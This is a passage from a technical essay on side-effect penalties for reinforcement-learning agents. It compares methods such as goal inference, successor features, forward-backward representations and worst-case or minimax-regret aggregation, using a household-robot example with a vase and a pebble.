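Another reply is to infer biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), whose programs infer preferences along with biases such as short-sighted planning. The rule becomes

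P(R, p | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, p) · P(R, p)

Adding up over the planners then gives a distribution over goals.

Suppose the tenant walks straight past the vase on five mornings, with the same costs as before and b at 1. A robot that allows only for random mistakes puts the chance that the tenant cares about the vase at about 0.01 percent. Now suppose the robot also considers a tenant who cares about the vase but thinks only of saving time when choosing a route. If it gives this possibility a prior of 10 percent, a careful tenant 40 percent and an indifferent one 50 percent, it puts the chance that the tenant cares at about 17 percent after the same five mornings.

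Joint inference thus prevents serious overconfidence. But the 17 percent comes from the prior (0.1 divided by 0.6), and it would be the same after 50 mornings because the short-sighted tenant and the indifferent one walk the same way. To tell them apart, the robot would have to see something like the tenant steadying the vase when it wobbles. Even then, its conclusion would be relative to the planners the designer included.

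### What a sharper distribution gives up

Because the weights sum to one, evidence for one goal lowers the weights on the others, so the penalty protects them less. Suppose the tenant might care about any one of five objects: the vase, the smoke alarm, a fan, a ladder and the pebble. Each day the tenant puts flowers in the vase, which is four times as likely if they care about the vase as if they care about any other object. For each object, the robot has a shortcut that would save it 1 unit of reward and ruin that object. It avoids the shortcut only if β times the object's weight is more than 1.

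| Days of watching | Weight on the vase | Weight on each other object | β needed to protect all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 1,028 |

With β at 10, the robot protects everything on the first two rows and only the vase after that. This is a sensible bet if the probabilities are right and the stakes are equal. But the smoke alarm lost its protection because people don't handle smoke alarms every day, not because the tenant showed indifference to it. Multiplying each probability by the goal's importance would help, but someone has to supply that importance, since the behavior contains little evidence of it.

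Learning also makes the penalty a less reliable backup. Designers add a side-effect penalty because the task reward may be wrong. If the same model of the tenant produces both the task reward and the weights, a mistake in that model affects both. Suppose a learned task reward and a separate penalty each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking the vase. Both fail together 1 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but this could rise to 10 percent if the errors share a cause.

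Krakovna and colleagues likewise thought it unclear how well an agent could learn a general rule about side effects from human oversight, since that would depend on how varied the training situations were. They expected a built-in penalty to be more robust, and suggested combining it with oversight so that people would need to give less feedback. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) similarly suggests combining inverse reinforcement learning with a simple rule for considering other agents.

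Some overlap between the information in the penalty and in the task reward is hard to avoid, because a penalty with no information about people protects pebbles over vases. A designer can still learn the weights from different people, tasks or data than those used for the task reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a reason to expect this to work. Side effects may be more similar across tasks than the main goals are, so an agent could learn a penalty from many tasks and apply it to a new one.

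### A prior that changes over time

Heitzig and Potham designed their power metric to avoid beliefs about what any particular person wants, partly because people's goals change and may not be clear from their behavior. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they suggest drawing the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would require statistical data instead of data about each individual. A model of the person would still be necessary because the metric depends on how they would act for each possible goal.

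They also propose a middle ground. The robot would begin with no idea which goals are likely and update a prior as it observes people. The equal sum over goals then becomes an expected value:

I(s) = log₂ Σ Pₜ(g) · C(s, g)^ζ

Here Pₜ(g) is the probability of goal g at time t, and C(s, g) is the person's capability to attain it. If the robot never updates, it preserves people's options without regard to what they want, as before. If it learns quickly and forgets nothing, it becomes an assistant that serves the goals it has inferred. The rates of learning and "unlearning" determine where it falls between the two. The power measure no longer satisfies the neutrality axiom, because it now depends on which goals a person can attain.

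Heitzig and Potham don't specify an update rule, and they haven't tested the idea. A simple option would be to apply Bayes' rule each day and then average the result with equal weights. In the example with five objects, the weight on the vase then settles at 0.5 and each other weight at 0.125, however long the tenant keeps buying flowers. No weight can fall below 0.1, so any β above 10 always protects all five objects. The robot still learns that the vase matters most and gives it four times the weight of any other object.

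The equal part of the mixture also limits the shared-failure problem, because a mistake about the tenant can remove at most half of an object's original weight. But it protects only goals on the list, and it gives each near-duplicate as much weight as any other goal. The robot can also influence its own evidence. If it breaks the vase, the tenant stops buying flowers, and within a few days the robot has less reason to think the tenant ever cared about vases.

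## Computing a penalty over many goals at once

However the designer chooses the weights, the agent has to calculate the penalty at every step. The general formula uses two attainable values for each goal, one for the current state and one for the baseline. With three or four goals, the agent can learn each value function separately. If every state is a goal, the agent needs to know how reachable each state is from every other state.

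The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. The flat's 200 states form 40,000 pairs, which fit easily in a computer's memory. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Adding one object with two possible conditions doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs.

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues kept such a table and updated it after every move. When the agent moved from s to s′, the program checked, for every state x that led to s and every state y reachable from s′, whether the move gave a shorter route from x to y. A single move could therefore change much of the table. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds, and suggested using a smaller set of representative states.

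### One network for all states and goals

A goal-conditioned value function is a single learned function that takes a state and a goal and returns the attainable value. Schaul and colleagues introduced the best-known kind, the universal value function approximator, in 2015. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes how to train one. At the start of each episode, the program draws a starting state and a goal from a chosen distribution and keeps the goal fixed until the episode ends. Because the network receives the goal as an input, what it learns about one goal can carry over to similar ones.

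The usual design, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) sets it out, has two parts:

Q(s, a, g) = h( u(s, a), v(g) )

Here u turns the state and action into a short list of numbers, v does the same for the goal, and h combines the two lists into a value. The memory needed depends on the size of the networks, not on the number of pairs.

Krakovna and colleagues used this design for a learned version of the future-task method. One small network processed the starting state and another processed the goal. Each had one hidden layer of 30 units and produced 5 numbers. The program multiplied each number from one network by the matching number from the other, added the products, and applied a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They chose these sizes after trying one to three layers, 10 to 200 hidden units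 and 5 to 50 output numbers.

The agent kept a store of 100 states it had visited. After every move, the program drew 10 of them at random as goals and adjusted the network so that its estimate for each goal came closer to γ times its best estimate one step later. Whenever the agent met a state that wasn't in the store, the new state had a 1 percent chance of replacing a random stored one.

The table compares the learned agents with exact ones. It gives interferences per episode in Sushi and side effects per episode elsewhere.

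| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The learned agents prevented 88 percent of the side effects in Vase, but only 65 percent in the world with three boxes, which was the one world where a learned version was the only option. The learned version took 0.2 seconds per episode there, or about five and a half hours for a run of 100,000 episodes.

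The averages may hide large differences between runs. Krakovna and colleagues trained 50 agents in each world and report 0.12 ± 0.05 for Vase. If the ±0.05 is a standard error, it is about what we would expect if six agents broke the vase in every episode and the other 44 never did. The figure for Box, 0.22 ± 0.06, fits the same pattern, with 11 of the 50 agents failing in every episode. Under this pattern, a designer who trains only one robot would face a 12 percent chance of getting one that always breaks vases, rather than getting a robot that occasionally breaks one.

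It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the network, because the learned and exact agents also differed in other ways. The learned agents used a γ of 0.95 and the exact agents used 0.99, so a goal 20 steps away was worth 0.36 to a learned agent and 0.82 to an exact one. The learned agents also trained for a tenth as many episodes in the two-box world. The team chose the highest β that left a learned agent at least 90 percent of its task reward, but required an exact agent to earn all of it.

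### Errors that do not cancel

Errors in a learned value function affect a penalty in a particular way. Suppose an action costs a bystander nothing, so the true difference in value is zero for every goal, but each estimated difference has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the penalty counts only decreases, the errors in one direction count and those in the other don't. The expected penalty is then

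σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

and averaging over more goals doesn't reduce it. With σ at 0.05, the harmless action gets a penalty of 0.02. That hardly matters when equal weights over states give a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase. With random reward functions, however, the penalty for breaking the vase was 0.005, a quarter of the penalty that the errors alone produce. Doing nothing avoids the false penalty, because the current state and the baseline are then the same and the network gives the same estimate for both. A noisy network therefore makes the agent more passive without making it more careful about vases.

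A single value per state and goal is also not enough for the future-task method if the world is random. The agent earns the filtered reward only if both it and the reference agent reach the goal. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.5 for each agent. If both are certain to arrive but equally slowly, the filtered value is 0.5. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of arriving almost at once and otherwise never arrives, the filtered value is about 0.25. The program would need the distribution of arrival times to distinguish these cases.

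### Successor features

A universal value function approximator has to learn how value depends on the goal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that every reward function is a weighted sum of known features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The list φ describes the features of what happens at a step, and the goal vector w gives the value of each feature. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In one of the paper's examples, an animal values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry, so only w changes and the features stay the same.

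The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it follows π:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of their totals:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent can learn ψ by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating each feature as a reward. It can then compute the policy's value for a new goal with one multiplication per feature.

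Suppose the features in the flat are "the vase is intact" and "the smoke alarm works", γ is 0.9, and the policy is to leave everything alone. Each feature that holds contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

| Goal | w | Value with everything intact, ψ = (10, 10) | Value after the vase breaks, ψ = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the alarm | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Keep both, equally important | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 5 |

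These are the values of one fixed policy, but a side-effect penalty needs the value of the best policy for each goal. Barreto and colleagues approximate it with generalized policy improvement. The agent stores several policies, each with its own successor features ψᵢ. For a new goal w, it calculates ψᵢ(s, a) · w for every stored policy and every action, and then takes the action with the highest result:

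π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

This policy does at least as well as every stored policy, and it can do better than all of them by following one in some states and another in others. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, that limit is 2, compared with a highest possible value of 100 when the maximum reward is 1 per step.

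The amount of memory the agent needs no longer depends on the number of goals. With 20 policies and 10 features, it stores 200 numbers per state and action, whether the penalty covers 50 goals or 50,000.

The stored policies affect which goals the penalty protects. Suppose none of them ever uses the fire escape. The estimated value of getting out that way is then zero both before and after the robot blocks it, so the robot gets no penalty for blocking it. Generalized policy improvement can combine behaviors from the stored policies, but it can't reveal the loss of a behavior that none of them includes.

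### Goals that the features cannot express

The features are a second restriction. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes a version with a continuous range of policies, one for each goal vector z. Given a new reward function, the program uses ordinary linear regression to find the z whose weighted sum of features is closest to that reward on the recorded states. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the resulting policy is optimal. Otherwise the agent pursues the nearest reward that the features can express.

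Suppose a tenant's goal is a working smoke alarm, but the designer forgot to include a feature for the alarm, so the only features are a constant and "the vase is intact". If the alarm works equally often in the record whether or not the vase is intact, the regression gives the vase feature a coefficient of zero and turns the goal into a constant reward. No action can reduce a constant reward, so the goal has no effect on the penalty, even if the designer gave it half the total weight.

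Suppose the alarm and the vase are correlated in the record, with the alarm working in 95 percent of the states where the vase is intact and 75 percent of those where it is broken. The regression then gives "the vase is intact" a weight of 0.2. This represents the tenant's wish for a working alarm as a weak wish for an intact vase, and the robot can still destroy the alarm without a penalty.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) partly counters this by showing that some performance guarantees hold even for tasks that are not weighted sums of the features. That is reassuring for an agent that has to do a somewhat unfamiliar task, but it doesn't help with the alarm, because the features contain no information about it.

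Touati and colleagues tested ten ways of choosing features automatically on 13 simulated tasks and several records of past behavior. Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are features that change slowly along the recorded moves, did well. Autoencoders, which the SafeLife experiments used, gave inconsistent results.

### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations do not need the list of features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Given M, the program can compute the policy's value for any reward function by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results.

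M is again a table with an entry for every pair of states, so they approximate it with two learned functions:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

F summarizes where a state leads, and B summarizes how an agent can get to a state. Each returns d numbers. The vector z selects the policy, and ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training record. The method has three steps:

1. The program trains F and B without any rewards. It repeatedly draws a recorded move, a random z and an unrelated recorded state s′, and adjusts F and B so that their predictions of visits to s′ agree from one step to the next.
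2. When someone supplies a reward function r, the program averages r(s) · B(s) over the recorded states. The result is the goal vector z.
3. The estimated attainable value of action a is F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

If the approximation is exact, the third step gives an optimal policy for r. This policy always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, which is, by construction, the policy's own value function for reward r. A policy that always picks the best action under its own value function is optimal.

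This covers every kind of goal in the general formula. For a single goal state g, z is B(g). For the event "the vase is intact", the program finds z by averaging over the recorded states as in step 2, counting 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one. Touati and Ollivier also combined goals after training. Adding B for two places sent the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting B for forbidden places made it go around them.

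The program has to calculate the loss for each bystander's goal and then average the losses. Averaging the goals into one z and calculating a single value gives the wrong answer. If "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken" have equal weight, their average is a constant reward, so the calculated loss from breaking the vase is zero. The correct average is 0.5, because the loss is 1 for a bystander who wants the vase intact and 0 for one who wants it broken. Each extra goal needs only another pass through the trained networks.

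In experiments with two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, performance improved as the number of dimensions, d, grew, and the best versions matched methods built for reaching goals. About 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pacman, which has an enormous number of possible screens. In the four-room maze with d at 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Touati and colleagues later reported that forward-backward agents with a good record to learn from reached 85 percent of the performance of agents trained directly on the reward.

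### How exact a compressed representation can be

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts successor features, which cover only rewards built from a fixed list of features, with forward-backward representations, which can in theory represent any reward. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Touati and colleagues point out, when the representation has a finite dimension d, both methods are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

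Touati and Ollivier showed that an exact representation exists if d is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that no smaller d allows an exact representation. If a robot in the flat has five actions, d has to be at least 1,000, so an exact version saves nothing over a table. With a smaller d, the error in the attainable value can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. A larger neural network doesn't help, because the limit comes from d.

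The policies depend on F, and F has to predict what those policies will do, so each keeps changing the other's target during training. The standard proof of convergence doesn't apply, and whether the method converges in general is an open question. In a world with three states and three actions, it hadn't reached the correct answer after 100,000 training steps.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B for one fixed policy, the recorded behavior. In the same small world, it reached its own correct answer within 40,000 steps. It scored best or close to best in 5 of 10 larger test domains. But it improves on the recorded behavior only once, so it can miss goals that need a longer chain of improvements. It was also not the best method for reaching single goal states, the kind of goal relative reachability uses, when the agent observed the state directly.

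Touati and Ollivier expect a small d to preserve long-range differences between states and blur local ones. This could be useful for a side-effect penalty. Suppose the record comes from random behavior in which the vase breaks about once in a thousand steps, while the pebble jumps to a random place about once in ten. With γ at 0.99, the best two-dimensional approximation of M for that behavior distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one but does not distinguish the pebble's positions. A penalty based on this approximation would discourage the robot from breaking the vase but not from gluing the pebble.

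But the approximation keeps the vase because breakage lasts, not because anyone values the vase. If the pebble moved as rarely as the vase breaks, the pebble's hundred possible positions would compete with the vase for the same few dimensions.

### Goals drawn from the agent's own history

Every method so far learns from a record of visited states, so how much each goal counts depends on that record as well as on the designer's weights. In a forward-backward representation, a reward at a state that never occurs in the record adds nothing to z. If the flat was never on fire while the robot collected data, the goal of getting out during a fire is left out, whatever weight the designer gives it.

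The store in the learned future-task method also changes the weights, because each state can occupy only one slot, however common it is. In the earlier example, drawing goals in proportion to how often they occurred in a record of the tenant's life gave sensible penalties of 0.8 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for gluing the pebble in its usual place. The state with an intact vase and the pebble in its usual place makes up 72 percent of that record, but at most 1 percent of a store of 100 different states.

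We can work out what the store would contain in the long run if each visit were an independent draw from the same record:

| | Share of the record | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 80% | about 67% |
| Pebble in its usual place | 90% | 2% |

The penalty is now about 0.67 for breaking the vase and 0.98 for gluing the pebble. A rule meant only to save memory has reversed their order. Keeping duplicates in the store, so that common states fill more slots, would restore the original order.

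The store is also slow to add new states. A new state has a 1 percent chance of being added each time the agent encounters it, so it takes about a hundred encounters on average before the state can serve as a goal. This hardly matters in gridworlds with 50,000 episodes, but a household robot might see the tenant's wheelchair ramp in use only a few times a year, so adding that state could take decades.

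### Missing a rare goal

Even if the program draws goals from the right distribution, a small sample often contains none of the rare ones. A goal with weight w is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − w)ⁿ.

| Goals drawn | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Sampling goals does less harm if the program keeps drawing new ones. In Krakovna and colleagues' algorithm, the agent draws new goals at every step. Suppose the goal of having a working smoke alarm has a weight of 0.01. Most samples of 10 goals omit it, but when a sample includes it, it counts for a tenth of the penalty instead of a hundredth. The penalty is still right on average, and an agent that learns slowly can average out the noise over many episodes.

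If the list stays fixed, as in attainable utility preservation, the error is permanent. If destroying the alarm saves the robot 1 unit of reward, then with exact weights the penalty protects the alarm once β is above 100. With a fixed list of 10 goals, there is a 90 percent chance that no value of β protects it. In the remaining cases, a β just above 10 is enough.

A designer who knows which rare goals matter can draw them more often and scale down their losses to compensate. If the program draws the alarm goal half the time and multiplies its loss by 0.02, the average penalty stays the same, but only about one in a thousand samples of 10 goals omits it. This doesn't help with important goals that the designer hasn't thought of.

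### Deriving the features from a prior over tasks

Since every estimator favors some goals, a designer could choose the goal distribution first and then look for the features that suit it best. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) works out how to do this for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without rewards and must then act well as soon as it receives a reward function. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best current methods of this kind are based on successor features and forward-backward representations.

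The quantity to maximize is the agent's average performance over reward functions drawn from a prior. Ollivier shows that a program can improve the features directly toward this end for several priors:

- **White noise.** Every state has an independent random reward.
- **Dirichlet.** Rewards are random, but states that often follow each other in the record tend to have similar ones.
- **Goal-reaching.** One state, drawn from the record, has a reward and all others have none.
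- **Scattered rewards.** Several such states have random weights, which can be positive or negative.

A program can also mix priors by alternating between them during training.

Successor features, an existing method, replace a reward with the closest weighted sum of features. Ollivier proves that this is the best strategy on average if the prior is white noise, so a designer who uses successor features has already adopted that prior, perhaps without noticing. This prior rests on the same independence assumption as the random reward functions in attainable utility preservation, which gave the vase very little weight.

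The goal-reaching prior also has a surprising consequence for penalties. The program draws a goal state s with probability ρ(s), its share of the record, but sets the reward there to 1/ρ(s) so that the mathematics still works in continuous spaces. The average contribution of each state to a penalty is then multiplied by

ρ(s) · 1/ρ(s) = 1

Scaling gives every state in the record equal weight again, whether common or rare. A designer who wants the penalty to reflect how people live would have to leave out the scaling.

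The Dirichlet prior looks more promising for the flat. If the pebble moves often and the vase rarely breaks, the prior makes the rewards for the pebble's places more similar while letting the rewards for intact and broken vase states differ. That shifts weight toward the vase, although the pebble's hundred places together can still outweigh it.

Features that are best on average can also be very narrow. Ollivier considers an agent that can go anywhere, has a γ close to 1 and may use only one feature. Under white noise or a Dirichlet prior, the best feature depends on the reward in just two states, and the agent goes to the one with the higher reward. A penalty based on that feature would not count the loss of any other state. Ollivier suggests mixing in goal-reaching priors, which require features that can detect a reward anywhere, but says it is unclear how far this would help. The paper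 contains no experiments.

Other methods make the prior explicit more simply. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes a family of methods that train on randomly generated rewards and learn to summarize them. Ollivier mentions one that generates its rewards with random neural networks, and notes that nobody knows how sensitive the results are to that choice.

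Ollivier, Touati and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all study an agent that receives a task and carries it out. None of them applies zero-shot methods to bystanders. These methods assume that the agent learns the exact reward function before it acts, whereas a side-effect penalty has to cover goals that may never become known.

Touati and Ollivier describe two options that would make such an application easier. The first is to replace the random z used in training with goal vectors that reflect prior information about rewards. A designer could use goals inferred from the tenant's behavior, so that the networks become most accurate for the goals with the most weight. The second is to train B on only part of the state, while F still receives all of it. In Ms. Pacman, B used only the character's position. In the flat, B could use only the vase's condition, which would remove the near-duplicate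 goals about the pebble. F would still receive the pebble's position, so the robot could learn when moving the pebble endangers the vase.

The designer would also have to decide whose moves go into the record. If it contains only the robot's moves, the networks estimate only what the robot could attain. A record of the tenant's moves would bring the estimates closer to the tenant's abilities, though it would provide little information about things the tenant could do but has never tried.

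## Averaging the losses or guarding against the worst one

Once an agent has estimated the loss on every goal, it needs an aggregation rule to combine those losses into one number. The rule can take the average, the largest loss or something in between, and the choice matters most to bystanders with unusual goals.

### Three places for a doll

The reward that Alamdari and colleagues add for the situation an agent leaves to others, γ · α₂ · F(s′), comes in three versions. F can be

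expected return: Σ P(V) · V(s′)

worst-case return: min V(s′), over every V with P(V) > 0

capped return: Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

They illustrate the difference with a gridworld in which several agents enter at different points. Each wants to play with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next, and every step carries a penalty of 1. With α₂ at 10, an agent rewarded for the expected return left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case return, it chose the place that minimized the distance to the furthest agent. With the capped return, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have left agent 6 worse off.

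A corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10 gives the same pattern. Suppose four people enter at cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, a fifth enters at cell 10, and the doll starts in cell 8.

| Rule | Where the doll ends up | Average walk | Longest walk | Extra walk for the fifth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Cell 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Worst-case return | Cell 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Capped return | Cell 8 | 5.6 | 8 | 0 |

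The expected return is best for the majority but leaves the person who differs from them worse off. The worst-case return depends only on the two people at the ends, so adding a hundred more people at cell 2 would not change where the doll is placed. The capped return protects the fifth person's position but leaves the other four with long walks.

The capped return is still an average, so it protects each person less as the number of people grows. Suppose the agent could save six steps by dropping the doll in cell 2. With five equally likely people, the fifth person's loss of six steps counts for 10 × 0.2 × 6 = 12, which is enough to stop the agent. With 20 equally likely people, it counts for only 10 × 0.05 × 6 = 3, and the agent drops the doll there. Alamdari and colleagues add that an agent with the capped return might harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it.

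The worst-case return has a different weakness, because it measures how badly off someone ends up rather than how much they lost. Suppose the list includes a person who can never get to the doll and has a value of −100 whatever the agent does. The minimum is then −100 everywhere, so the agent has no reason to consider anyone. A designer can avoid this by using the largest loss relative to the baseline instead of the lowest value.

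### When every irreversible act is the worst

A worst-case side-effect penalty replaces the sum in the general formula with a maximum:

penalty = max f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) ), over every goal x with wₓ > 0

The weights now only determine which goals are on the list, so a goal with a weight of one in a million has as much influence as one with a weight of a half.

If every state is a possible goal, the largest loss is 1 whenever an action makes any state unreachable. The last column of the table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and again assumes that moving the pebble takes ten steps.

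| Shortcuts the robot takes | Average loss | Worst loss, no discounting | Worst loss, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Glues the pebble | 0.99 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |

Without discounting, breaking the vase and gluing the pebble receive the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues had rejected the reversibility penalty for the same fault. A worst-case penalty over all states also couldn't distinguish between the two pushes in their Box world.

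The tie also gives the robot a perverse incentive to take both shortcuts. If each shortcut saves 1 unit of reward and β is 1.5, the robot loses 0.5 by taking one shortcut but gains 0.5 by taking both, because it incurs the penalty only once. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step would restore a separate penalty for each shortcut, but a single action that broke a hundred vases would still be penalized no more than one that broke a single vase.

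With discounting, breaking the vase counts as a worse loss than gluing the pebble, but only by luck. Breaking the vase rules out the flat's current state, which has a value of 1. Gluing the pebble where it is rules out only states ten steps away. If the robot nudged the pebble before gluing it, the worst loss would be 1 again.

Near-duplicate goals don't affect the worst case, which is an advantage. Listing a goal ten times, or splitting a broken vase into nine shard patterns, leaves the maximum unchanged. The drawback is that evidence about what people want doesn't change it either. Observing the flat can lower the probability that the tenant cares about the pebble, but Bayes' rule almost never lowers it to exactly zero, so the penalty still protects the pebble fully.

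A designer could drop every goal with a probability below, say, 1 percent. That would bring back the problem of duplicates in reverse. A goal with a probability of 5 percent would stay, but if it were listed as ten versions with a probability of 0.5 percent each, all ten would be dropped.

### Regret and what to ask

The minimax-regret rule is another way to be cautious without probabilities. It picks the action with the smallest maximum regret across the possible goals. An agent's regret for a goal is the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved had it known this was the real goal.

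Suppose a shortcut saves g units and breaks a vase that the tenant might value at c units or at nothing. The robot's regret is c − g if it takes the shortcut and the tenant cares, and g if it takes the detour and the tenant doesn't. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore takes the shortcut when g is more than c/2. To take it under the worst case, g has to be more than c, and under the average, g has to be more than c times the probability that the tenant cares. If c is 10 and that probability is 10 percent, the robot takes the shortcut when it saves more than 5 units under minimax regret, 10 under the worst case and 1 under the average.

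*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares minimax regret with the worst-case rule for agents that learn a person's reward by asking questions. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best policy for the person's real reward, but took considerably longer to compute.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use regret to decide which side effects an agent should ask its user about. They label each feature of the world as free (the agent may change it), locked (the agent may not change it) or unknown. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. It may ask one question about at most k features.

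In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot first works out the best route for each possible set of permissions. One box and one door are not on any of these routes, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

It then compares the questions it could ask. For a question Q,

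maximum regret(Q) = max [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ]

Here C is the set of features the user would really allow the robot to change, Q′ is any other question of the same size, and u is the value of the best permitted route once the robot has the answer. The maximum is over all C and Q′.

Suppose the only route the robot knows to be safe costs 10, crossing the carpet would reduce the cost to 4, and opening the door would reduce it to 7. The robot can ask about one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is locked and the door was free, for a regret of 3. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is locked and the carpet was free, for a regret of 6, so it should ask about the carpet.

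Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found the minimax question, the one with the smallest maximum regret. Exhaustive search did too, but took more computation. A greedy method that builds up the question step by step often did equally well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions were good. The minimax question also usually beat the greedy one on expected regret, which they calculated using an assumed probability that the user would say yes.

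Here the robot uses regret only to choose what to ask. Its behavior follows a much stricter worst-case rule, which forbids changing any feature without permission. This rule works for ten carpets, but if the list of features included every pebble and speck of dust, the robot might have no permitted route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers the case where the agent knows of no safe policy. Its algorithm aims to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. In both papers the agent asks its user, who may not know what bystanders want.

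### Planning for the worst reward

If nobody is available to answer questions, the agent can treat its own stated reward as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer wrote the reward with particular training environments in mind. A stated reward is therefore likely to the extent that it produces good behavior in those environments, as judged by the true reward:

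P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp( b · true value of the resulting behavior in training )

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward. If the training environment contained no lava, the designer would have had no reason to mention it, so rewards that penalize lava, ignore it or favor it all fit the evidence equally well.

Maximizing the expected reward discards this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average reward function. Suppose a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and crossing it saves 2 units. Crossing is worth 2 on average, so the robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several possible rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. The worst case for crossing is −8, so the robot goes around.

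A side-effect penalty that counts only decreases already provides some of this caution. It leaves out the possible gain of 10, so the average loss is 10/3, or about 3.3. With β at 1, that is more than the 2 units saved, so the robot goes around the lava without any worst-case rule.

In the tests, the training map had no lava and the test map was 5 percent lava. Agents that took the stated reward literally drove into lava far more often than agents that planned for the worst sampled reward. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The task became much harder for every method when the stated reward depended on a classifier that labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

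Taking the worst reward separately at each step was more reliable than choosing one worst reward for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because they sampled only a limited number of rewards. The stepwise version needs one sampled reward that penalizes lava and another that penalizes some other terrain, while the whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that penalizes both.

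They also found that worst-case planning needs a reference point. Suppose action A is worth 4 under one reward function and 3 under another, and action B is worth 5 and 1. Worst-case planning chooses A, because its lowest value is 3 and B's is 1. Adding 10 to every value under the second function doesn't change how that function ranks the actions, but worst-case planning now chooses B, whose lowest value is 5 while A's is 4. Averaging chooses A both times. Side-effect penalties avoid this problem by measuring losses from a baseline.

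Caution has a cost that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids "a giant pot of gold".

### A dial between the average and the worst case

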